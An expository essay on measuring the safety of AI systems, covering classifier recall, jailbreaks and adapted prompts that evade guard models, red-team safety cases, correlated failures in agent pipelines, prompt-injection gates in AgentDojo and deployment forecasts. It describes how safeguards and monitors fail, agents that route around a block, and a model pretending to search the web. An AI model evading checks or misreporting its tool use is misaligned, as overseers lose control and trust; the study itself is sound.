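A harmful message that passes the classifier does no damage if the language model refuses to answer it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the general point that the share of attacks a filter blocks is not the same as the share that fail. The difference can help or hurt the service.

Suppose the language model would refuse 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful messages without the classifier and answer the other 100. If the classifier's 50 misses are spread evenly, the model answers only five of them. But the classifier may catch all 900 messages that the model would have refused anyway and only half of the 100 it would have answered. Recall is still 95%, but the service gives 50 harmful answers instead of five. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes this case. A developer can check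 for it by measuring recall only on harmful messages that the model answers when the classifier is off.

Tests of attacks on chatbots may overstate the risk, because most leave out the filters that a real service would have. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), tested the whole pipeline and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. This would reassure a particular company only if it runs a filter that detects the attack in question.

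The classifier's recall also applies only to the messages that reach it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* (2025) explains that in the company's service, smaller and faster classifiers choose which content its larger safety model assesses. If the small classifiers passed on 90% of harmful messages and the larger model caught 95% of those, the combined recall would be 85.5%. Of 1,000 harmful messages a day, 145 would get through instead of 50. The larger model also sometimes runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it. It can still intervene, but a user may already have read part of the answer, and recall counts late catches the same as timely ones.

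Small differences in how a test is set up can change its result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence whose benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending on which text the testers let it read, even though the attacks, prompts and judge stayed the same. A stronger attack would not have revealed the problem, so testers have to check that a classifier reads the same text in the test as it will in the service.

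### Harm of a kind that the test left out

If the harmful messages in a test and those in use are exchangeable, the recall measured in the test also applies in use, even when harmful messages become more or less common. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this condition to certify the miss rate of a classifier that screens the actions of AI agents. The guarantee is marginal. With too few calibration examples, the method can meet it only by blocking everything, as in claim filtering.

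A classifier's recall in the service can differ from its recall in testing when the mix of harms changes. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of openly abusive messages and 68% of calmly worded requests for dangerous instructions. If nine in ten harmful test messages are abusive, its test recall is 95%. If the two kinds are equally common in the service, its recall there is 83%, and it misses 170 of every 1,000 harmful messages instead of 50.

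Published scores vary by more than this. *RealGuard* (2026) compares safety classifiers on five collections of chatbot responses. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, had an F1 score of 90% on the collection called XSTest and 45% on SafeRLHF. Its recall on XSTest must have been at least 82%, but its recall on SafeRLHF could have been anywhere from 29%, if every alarm was correct, to 100%, if most were false. The choice of collection can also reverse a comparison. Llama Guard 3 scored slightly higher than the strict version of a much smaller classifier, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, on XSTest but 22 points lower on SafeRLHF. All ten conventional classifiers scored lowest on SafeRLHF, so part of the drop in Llama Guard 3's score comes from the collection and its labels.

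*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports the most extreme mismatch. A toxic-language detector screened 1,040 chatbot responses to attacks and flagged three, none of which were among the 48 that the reference labels counted as successful attacks. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions in polite or neutral words, which the detector was not built to recognise. It may still be excellent at finding insults, but because it caught none of the 48, the 95% upper bound on its recall for successful attacks like these is about 6%.

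### People who adapt to the classifier

Topics drift unintentionally, but some users study a classifier's decisions and change their messages to get past it. Because these messages are adapted to the classifier, they are no longer exchangeable with those in the test. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that one guard model's accuracy on harmful prompts fell from 99.7% to 22% when testers tuned the prompts to that model.

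How many more harmful messages get through depends on how many people go to this trouble. In the example with 1,000 harmful messages a day, suppose 5% come from such people and the classifier's recall is 22% on those messages and still 95% on the rest. The number that get through rises from 50 to about 87, and 39 of those come from this small group. These people may also be the most likely to do serious harm, which a count of messages does not measure.

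Some requests would defeat a classifier even if nobody had studied it, because a chemistry teacher and a poisoner can ask the same question and give the same reason for asking. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) shows more generally that when attackers can reproduce all the context available to the defence, no safeguard based on that context alone can be reliable while keeping the model useful for legitimate work. The paper proposes adding credentials that are hard to copy and that predict what the person will do. A company would then have to measure how often the wrong people obtain them.

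### What a formal certificate for a classifier covers

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that testing by attack can rule out only the attacks somebody tried. They attempt a mathematical proof for toxic-language classifiers, an approach that might seem to avoid the dependence on test examples.

A classifier of this kind turns a prompt into a long list of numbers x, called an activation. Its last layer, the classification head, then computes a score from w · x + b, where w and b are fixed in training, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues take the activations of 10,000 known toxic prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The lowest value that the head can produce anywhere in the box is

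Σ min(w_i · l_i, w_i · u_i) + b.

If even this value is above the threshold, the head provably flags every activation in the box, including any from prompts nobody has written yet. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Every box for every classifier failed, because each contained points that the head would let through. This is limited evidence of danger, because a box around a cloud of points is mostly empty. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the corners of a cube with that many dimensions are 64 times as far from the centre as its faces are. The points that fail may not correspond to any possible prompt, and Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn such points back into text. A box can also be too small to cover most toxic prompts. The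 single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23 of 100 toxic prompts that were not used to build it, so even a successful proof would have left out most new ones.

They therefore also fit a mixture of bell curves to the activations and compute how much of it lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the certified share was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at a much stricter threshold, which would also block more harmless messages. The certificates cover only the classification heads of these three classifiers, on activations distributed like those of the known toxic prompts, so they do not cover requests for dangerous instructions or toxic prompts that the earlier layers represent in some new way. The proof about the head is sound, but a developer who applies it to a service still has to assume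 that future harmful messages will resemble the known ones.

### One successful attack and many failed ones

Pingyu Wu, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu argued in September 2026 that one successful attack proves that some harm remains, but showing that none remains requires evidence about the whole system. If 300 attacks all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate of similar attacks, but no bound for other kinds of attack. *The Same Zero* (2026) applies the same caution to a defence for AI agents. The defence survived seven rounds of adapted attacks, but its testers did not take this as evidence that it was unbreakable.

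A single successful attack shows only that harm is possible. A service with 10 million messages a day will almost certainly have some, and a regulator who treated one as disqualifying would have to shut down every chatbot. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard makes infinitely many errors, but notes that this does not set a minimum average error rate. The theorem also does not determine how likely or how harmful a successful attack is, so the error rate, likelihood and harm all have to be measured.

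Counting harmful answers directly takes a very large sample when they are rare. If 50 of 10 million answers a day are harmful, a company would have to audit about 600,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It could sample more heavily from suspicious conversations, but the most successful attackers may be those who arouse no suspicion. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks what a developer should measure instead, and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk.

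### A safety case based on the time it takes to evade safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI staff helped to write. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They estimate how much time a person would need to get past all the safeguards together, and whether that would deter them. They do not use the recall of any classifier.

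The evaluation has four steps.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, people paid to evade the safeguards, tries to get the assistant to fulfil these requests. The developer records how many each member has fulfilled after a given amount of time. Each answer earns between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the assistant without safeguards.
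3. The developer does not ban red-team members, since that would interrupt the search for weaknesses. The system tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their record. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve and feeds it into an "uplift model", which converts the extra time into risk.

The uplift model also needs estimates of how a novice's chance of success depends on the time spent and how much time novices are willing to spend. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people a year consider an attack, and those who persist long enough succeed 5% of the time.

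| | Time needed | People willing to spend it | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 20% | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 9 months | 4% | 0.2 |

The assistant with safeguards adds 0.1 expected successes a year. The developer multiplies this by the harm per success and compares the result with a limit chosen in advance. If evading the safeguards took one month instead of six, the total time needed would be four months. With 15% of people willing to spend that long, the assistant would add 0.65 expected successes a year, more than six times as many. This estimate is much closer to the target quantity than recall is, because the red team's test includes repeated attempts, bans and the model's own refusals. But the estimate of how much time people are willing to spend comes partly from a survey of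 experts, so the result is a forecast with no stated confidence level.

Clymer and colleagues list their premises explicitly, so readers can see where the argument could fail. They claim only that the assistant does not add too much risk through novices following one particular route to harm. A separate premise rules out other routes and more capable attackers. The argument also requires that the test requests be representative and that the model behave in the test as it does in use.

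They also require red-team members to be more competent on average than individual novices, with comparable resources and good incentives. This may not be enough, because there are more novices than testers. If each of 20 testers has a 5% chance of finding a general way past the safeguards, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. If each of 1,000 novices has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If that person publishes the method, everyone needs less time to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues recognise that safeguards can become less effective as the number of adversaries grows. The developer they describe therefore keeps the red team working after release, pays outsiders for reports of weaknesses and watches for circulating methods of getting past the safeguards.

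The tested safeguards must be a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, meaning they are no stronger. A developer can meet this condition on the day of release and violate it a month later. In the example at the start, the classifier blocks about 50,000 harmless messages a day, and complaints from those users give the company a reason to relax the threshold. Each time it does, the deployed safeguards become weaker than the tested ones. The hypothetical developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to close newly discovered gaps. These updates should help, but each one produces a system that the red team has not fully tested.

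Timely correction has to make up for whatever the tests miss. The developer forecasts the risk one month ahead and commits to fixing the safeguards, or restricting access, before the risk exceeds the limit. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer would need. The forecast must also allow for the safeguards suddenly failing completely. In the invented example, the assistant without safeguards adds 0.9 expected successes a year, so a complete failure corrected after a month adds about 0.075, and one that lasts six months adds 0.45. These figures assume that the danger ends with the correction, but someone who obtained answers during the failure can still use them to finish an attempt after the safeguards are repaired.

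## Reliable steps and reliable tasks in AI agents

A chatbot's safeguards can screen one message at a time, but an AI agent that pays invoices or books a trip may take dozens of actions before it finishes. It reads documents, calls software tools, hands work to other agents and sometimes waits for a checking model to approve its next action. Developers can measure how often each of these parts works, but a customer needs to know how often the agent completes the whole task, or episode, safely.

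Developers can derive a bound on a task's failure rate from bounds on its parts only if they assume something about how often the parts fail together. If the agent reacts to its own safeguards, they must also assume something about what it does after a safeguard blocks it.

### Steps in series and checks in parallel

Suppose a task has five steps, each step works 95% of the time, and the task fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, all five steps work with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. Without independence, the developer can still add up the failure probabilities, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

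P(all steps work) ≥ 1 − (sum of the failure probabilities).

For five steps this gives 75%. The true rate is that low if each step fails on a different five tasks out of 100. With twenty such steps, all 100 tasks would fail. If all the steps fail on the same five tasks, 95 tasks succeed, however many steps there are.

| Steps, each 95% reliable | Task succeeds if failures are independent | Guaranteed minimum | Highest possible |
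|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 95% |

Steps in one pipeline often share inputs and a language model, so their errors tend to coincide. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that adding up the steps' failure probabilities then overstates the risk.

Coinciding failures have the opposite effect on redundant checks. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful actions, and an action gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful actions get through. If both filters miss the same actions, 5% do, and the second filter adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

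m² + φ · m(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each filter and φ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the joint miss rate, to 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

Ray gives matching bounds for false alarms when a gate blocks any action that at least one judge flags. If each of two judges wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, the gate blocks between 0.5% and 1% of them. In the worst case, adding the second judge doubles the false alarms and catches no additional harmful actions.

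A developer who assumes nothing about how step failures depend on each other must show that each step fails at most 0.25% of the time to guarantee that a twenty-step task works 95% of the time. By the 3/n rule, that takes 1,200 tests without a failure for each step, or 24,000 in all, and more if all twenty bounds must hold at once with 95% confidence. Sixty runs of the complete task without a failure would support the same claim directly, provided the test tasks resemble real ones and someone can tell whether each run succeeded.

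### Success rates that depend on earlier steps

Multiplying success rates is correct without independence if each rate is conditional on success so far:

P(all work) = P(1 works) · P(2 works, given 1 did) · P(3 works, given 1 and 2 did) · …

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) build a safety proposal on this formula in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that an agent needs three separately certified layers because the information for each kind of check arrives at a different time. Their example is a robot in a care home. Before the robot moves, a user layer compares its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. Once sensor data arrives, an operational layer checks whether the robot may act under current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer limits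 speed and force while the robot moves.

If the user layer works 95% of the time, and each of the two later layers works in 98% of the cases where the earlier ones did, the system works about 91% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98). A developer who knew only that each layer works 95% of the time could guarantee just 85%.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer an intermediate bound for a developer who knows how often each pair of layers fails together, which adds the three pairwise rates to the 85%. This sum is not a valid lower bound. If all three layers fail on the same 5% of tasks, it gives 85% + 3 × 5% = 100%, although the system works only 95% of the time. Adding only two of the three pairwise rates gives a valid bound, which is 95% in this case.

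The conditional rates are hard to estimate because standard methods assume independent observations, while each step of an agent depends on what came before it. Bensalem and colleagues add that a new language model requires new estimates, even if the layers stay the same. They call their bounds a certification target and do not regard them as ready for use.

Errors can also spread. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses outputs in which an early deviation raises the chance of further deviations at every later position. A check that finds and corrects the deviation confines its effects to the output produced before the check, but the checker must be able to judge unfinished work.

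An experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how much a step's reliability can depend on the step before it. An agent running the model mistral-small-24b failed 37% of its missions when it took over work from another copy of itself, and 6% when it took over from the much stronger grok-4.5. A success rate measured in one of these pipelines would be badly wrong for the other.

### How often two agents fail together

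The main experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured this dependence over 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent handed its work to a second, and a program with fixed rules scored both, for example on whether they applied a refund policy or respected a payment limit. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company, with 6,000 missions for each pairing.

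| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail: predicted if independent | Both fail: observed | Both succeed: predicted if independent | Both succeed: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 38% | 60% |
| Same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 48% |
| Other company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 39% | 58% |

With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 (90%) of those. The product formula therefore gave far too low a success rate for the chain, in which both agents had to succeed. But if a developer had kept the second agent as a backup and expected both to fail on 15% of missions, the actual rate would have been 36%.

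Bensalem and colleagues also expect layers that share a language model to fail together, and conclude that the resulting bounds will be valid but too cautious. This is right for their design, which needs every layer to succeed, but would be wrong for layers that serve as backups for one another.

Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between failures but did not remove it. With two copies of the same model, the odds of the second agent failing were about 780 times higher on missions where the first had failed. With a different model, they were 110 to 130 times higher, and whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference. The two agents still failed together about twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

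Some of the association could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same association in two smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output, so the handoff cannot explain all of it. They acknowledge that the replacement models also differed in ability, which their design cannot fully separate from the effect of sharing a model. Failures were also very common in the main experiment, and a developer cannot assume that rare failures would coincide to the same degree.

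Different models can have strongly correlated errors on other kinds of task too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates and finds that 30 answers from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. At that level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 1.7. Models from one family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

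### Certificates that do not assume independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues reject three ways of certifying a group of agents from data on its members. One, multiplying the success rates, overstates the benefit of backups. Another, using the guaranteed minimum, avoids that mistake but gives zero for any m agents whose average reliability is at most 1 − 1/m, such as four agents at 75%.

The third way is to fit a statistical model of the dependence, and its flaw is harder to notice. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of missions, and any two of them succeed together on 46.5%. A standard model attributes the dependence to one shared factor that follows a bell curve, and it implies that all three succeed together on 39.2% of missions. But the individual and pairwise rates are equally compatible with 33.0%.

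Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data with a true rate of 33.0% and computed a 95% lower bound from the fitted model. With 250 missions, the bound was at or below the true rate in only 72 of 200 simulations. With 2,000 missions, it was in only 2 of 200, because the extra data moved the bound closer to the wrong value of 39.2%. When the data followed the model, the bound was valid about 95% of the time. A developer who sees only individual and pairwise rates cannot tell whether the data follow the model.

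Their own certificate has three tiers, depending on what the developer measured:

- **Tier 0:** The developer runs the complete pipeline and computes an ordinary lower bound from the number of successes.
- **Tier 1:** The developer measures how often individual agents, pairs and perhaps larger groups succeed together. A linear program then searches every joint distribution compatible with these rates, allowing for sampling error, and returns the lowest possible success rate for the whole.
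- **Tier 2:** The developer fits a model of the dependence. The result may help with diagnosis but never counts as a guarantee.

In a test of four agents, all copies of one model, all four succeeded on 53.3% of 717 missions. Tier 1 certified a lower bound of 24.6% using only the individual and pairwise success rates. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%. Computing it directly from the missions on which all four succeeded, as in Tier 0, would give about 50%.

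The software uses Tier 1 unless the developer declares that the complete pipeline ran. Forgetting the declaration gives a weaker but valid bound, whereas a false declaration makes the certificate unsound, and the recorded results would not show the mistake. Tier 1's linear program has 2^m variables for m agents, which Bhardwaj and colleagues consider practical for up to eight agents but out of reach for a pipeline of fifty.

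### More checks of the same kind

If one check misses too many errors, a developer may add several more and accept an answer only when all of them approve. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much this helps when the checks tend to miss the same errors. In his example, half of the answers are wrong, and each check approves all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

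| Checks | Wrong share of accepted answers if checks are independent | Wrong share with correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With five checks, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate 20-fold, because some wrong answers are easier to spot than others. The first check removes most of the easy ones, so most of the wrong answers that reach later checks are ones this kind of check tends to miss. If 5% of the wrong answers pass every check, at least 4.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, no matter how many checks the developer adds.

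Real checks also reject some right answers, so adding checks can make the accepted answers worse. Han shows that this eventually happens if right answers that pass nearly every check are rarer than wrong answers that do. The accepted answers improve up to a certain number of checks and get worse after that.

His figures come from a mathematical model, but measured correlations can be higher than 0.3. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines an automatic checker that marks eight attempts by one language model at the same problem. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight attempts gave a tester only as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent attempts would. Correlation was close to zero for simple formatting problems and highest where the checker had to interpret the structure of an answer, such as a fraction or an interval.

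Dependence between errors can also remove the benefit of a majority vote. In simulations for *VStress* (2026), every judge had the same error rate, and only the pattern of dependence between their errors varied. When the errors were independent, taking the majority of five verdicts raised accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, from 66% to 77%. In the worst pattern, it lowered accuracy to 65%.

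Han recommends using a different kind of check, such as another family of models, a software tool or a new source of evidence. He also says developers can estimate the correlation by collecting two verdicts on each of a sample of wrong answers. The benefit of varying the method may be small. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote two versions of a formal specification. Writing them in two different formal languages reduced the share of wrong pairs with identical mistakes from 25% to 22% on one set of problems and from 10% to 6% on another.

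### A final check and repeated repairs

Some tasks allow a final check that never accepts a wrong result. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) proves that if a programming agent can deliver a program only after it passes such a check, every delivered program meets its specification. The reliability of the earlier steps then affects only how often the agent succeeds, and the developer doesn't need to assume anything about dependence between steps. The specification may still fail to express what the user wanted.

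Tests and AI judges do not meet this condition, because they sometimes accept an incorrect program. Suppose an agent writes a correct program on 10% of its attempts and keeps trying until the tests pass. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 correct and 45 incorrect programs pass, so 31% of the delivered programs are incorrect. The 5% rate applies to a single attempt, so a bound on unsafe deliveries must cover the whole series of attempts.

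Priami also bounds how often repeated repairs fail. If every attempt has at least a probability p of success, whatever happened before it, the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)^n. An average success rate cannot be used as p. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but half of the tasks remain unsolved after ten attempts. Using 50% as p would predict that at most about 0.1% remain unsolved.

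### When a blocked agent tries something else

Even a developer who knows exactly how a gate's errors coincide may be unable to predict the gate's effect, because the agent can respond when the gate blocks it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so better-calibrated confidence in single steps does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task.

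Ray demonstrates the problem with two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant makes two payments in each episode. The first is unauthorised 10% of the time, and the judge gives every payment the same score, so its scores don't distinguish unauthorised payments from legitimate ones. If the first payment goes through, the second is always legitimate in both systems. If the first is blocked, the agent in system A makes a legitimate second payment, but the agent in system B looks for a way around the block, and its second payment is unauthorised half of the time.

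| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes without a gate | 10% | 10% |
| Unsafe episodes if the gate always blocks the first payment only | 0% | 50% |
| Legitimate payments blocked per episode when no unauthorised payment may pass | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The same gate makes system A safe and system B five times as dangerous. The judge's error rates are the same in both systems, and so are all records of episodes without a gate. Ray proves that no analysis of such data, however large the sample, can distinguish the two systems. To distinguish them, the developer has to observe what the agent does after a block.

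A gate can make better decisions if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a second model, Ray assumes that an agent retries after a block. The retry is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high risk score, but only 2% of the time if it had a low one, and the judge gives both kinds of retry the same score. With unsafe episodes limited to 5%, the best gate that keeps a record blocks an average of 0.55 harmless actions per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

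### Calibrating on steps or on whole episodes

Ray gives two ways to set a gate's threshold with conformal risk control so that at most a fraction δ of H-step episodes are unsafe.

One way to extend a per-step guarantee to a whole task is to divide the permitted error among the steps. For 20 steps and a limit of 5%, the gate may miss at most 0.25% of violating actions at each step. The total then stays within 5%, however the steps depend on one another. The method needs at least 399 examples of violating actions to reach 0.25%, and with fewer it blocks every action. This happened in a test with a 5% limit for a single step. The calibrated gates for all 23 judges blocked every action because they were calibrated on only half of the 35 available violations, which was too small a sample.

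The other way treats a whole episode as one example. For each calibration episode, the developer records the lowest risk score the judge gave any violating action. The episode is unsafe at a given threshold if that score falls below the threshold. The developer then calibrates the share of unsafe episodes directly, without dividing by 20. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 episodes. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) takes the same approach to agents that search for information and use tools. The steps within an episode may depend on one another in any way, but complete episodes must be exchangeable with those in deployment.

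*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) identifies a similar gap in systems that pass a question from one language model to another. Existing conformal guarantees for such systems, including one that covers the routing of questions as a whole, do not by themselves measure how much each stage's accepted errors add to the risk over all questions. They also do not show how separate checks on the stages could control the risk of the complete procedure.

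An agent's reactions to the gate can invalidate either method. If the developer collects calibration data without a gate, and the gate then changes what the agent proposes, the deployed cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter, but a stricter threshold might cause more violations, as in system B. The developer can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold first, then running new episodes with the gate on and counting the unsafe ones. This amounts to a Tier 0 certificate for the agent and its gate together.

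### 949 episodes with and without a gate

Ray ran such a comparison, though without certifying either gate. An agent running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, worked through 949 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Some of the text the agent read contained planted instructions, and an episode counted as unsafe if the agent carried them out. The agent repeated the episodes with each of two gates, which used different judges and thresholds.

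| | Unsafe episodes | Tasks completed | Tool calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Lighter gate | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| Stricter gate | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The stricter gate prevented most unsafe outcomes, but it blocked nearly four in five tool calls and cut the number of completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lighter gate's effect on safety was not statistically significant.

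The overall averages combine very different kinds of task. In the 560 office episodes, the agent never followed a planted instruction, even without a gate, so there were no unsafe outcomes to prevent. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of its calls and reduced task completion from 26% to 16%. In the other 389 episodes, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 11.6% to 1.0%. How much safety a company gained, and how much task completion it lost, would therefore depend on which tasks its customers gave the agent.

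Ray reran those 389 episodes and compared the outcomes one by one to see whether the gates also caused failures. With the stricter gate, 34 episodes were unsafe only without the gate and 5 were unsafe only with it. With the lighter gate, 29 were unsafe only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the failures that occurred only with a gate as proof that blocking an action can lead the agent to take a different unsafe one.

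This is plausible, but some of these failures may be due to chance. Even without a gate, the agent had 45 unsafe episodes in the first run and 38 in the second. At least seven episodes must therefore have changed outcome without any gate involved, more than the five that were unsafe only with the stricter gate. Comparing several ungated runs episode by episode would show how many changes to expect by chance.

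## Benchmark scores and behaviour in deployment

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Every benchmark score depends on the mix of cases, just as the value of the gates depended on the mix of tasks in Ray's 949 episodes. A developer who reports that a model behaved unsafely in 0.1% of cases has measured that rate for the benchmark's mix of cases and for the software the tester put around the model. A customer wants to know how often the model will behave unsafely in a product, where the cases and the software are different and the model itself may behave differently.

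### The untested share of traffic

Divide a product's traffic into kinds of situation, such as coding questions, medical questions and work in a user's mailbox. Let w₁ to wₘ be the shares of the kinds that the benchmark represents and r₁ to rₘ the failure rates on them. The remaining share, w₀, has an unknown failure rate r₀. The overall failure rate is

R = w₁ · r₁ + … + wₘ · rₘ + w₀ · r₀.

Multiplying each term by the average harm of a failure of that kind gives the expected harm. Benchmark coverage, 1 − w₀, is the share of deployment situations that the test cases represent.

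Suppose a benchmark represents 90% of traffic and the model fails on 0.1% of that traffic. If the developer knows nothing about the other 10%, r₀ could be anything from zero to 100%, so R lies between 0.09% and 10.09%. More tests of the same kinds hardly help, because the upper limit would still be 10% even if the tested failure rate were zero. Raising coverage to 99% would lower the limit to 1.1%, and getting it below 0.2% would require coverage of about 99.9%.

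Few people would expect a model to fail every time in untested situations. R is below 1% if r₀ is below 9.1%, so this weaker claim holds even if the model fails 90 times as often on the untested share as on the rest. Assuming that r₀ is below 9.1% may be reasonable for a chatbot whose untested traffic consists of unusual languages and hobbies, but it is harder to defend if the untested share includes tasks where an agent has access to bank accounts. In either case, the developer needs evidence about r₀ from outside the benchmark.

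### Reweighting to real traffic

Benchmarks often include cases because they are difficult or because they are easy to collect, so the mix rarely matches any product's traffic. A developer who knows the traffic can correct for this by weighting each type of case by its share of the traffic instead of its share of the benchmark, which is equivalent to weighting each case by its density ratio.

| Kind of question | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of a coding service | Share of a health service |
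|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.1% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| General advice | 0.5% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Medical | 4% | 50% | 5% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | | 2.2% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

The benchmark's average of 2.2% overestimates the rate for the coding service and underestimates it for the health service, although the model's behaviour on any given kind of question is the same in the benchmark and both services.

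Reweighting needs enough test cases of each kind. If a benchmark had only 20 medical questions and the model answered all of them safely, the 95% upper bound on its medical failure rate would be about 14%. At that rate, medical failures alone could give the health service an overall failure rate of 11%. Reweighting can't account for kinds of cases missing from the benchmark, because their failure rates haven't been measured.

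Using a benchmark score to predict failures in deployment also assumes that the failure rate for each kind of input is the same in the test as in use. Medical questions in a benchmark may be short and clearly written, while patients leave out important facts. The rate can also change because the product runs the model differently, or because the model detects the test and behaves differently.

### Forecasts checked against production

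Developers can nearly match the mix of conversations a model will see in deployment by testing it on real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

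When a misbehaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time on the same comparisons, little better than chance. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

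Much of that correlation could arise because some misbehaviours are always more common than others. A forecast of no change could also get this right, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than such a forecast. The simulation was closer than the forecast to the measured rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that stayed roughly the same. It is therefore most useful for noticing that a new model behaves differently.

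The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed any difference in traffic. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the production system, so reweighting the traffic could not have corrected the forecast. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

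The study leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the forecasts are untested for those uses. The same grader scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so comparing them could not reveal the grader's own errors. The misbehaviour rate also changes after release, partly because OpenAI adjusts its systems. For the typical category, it varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next.

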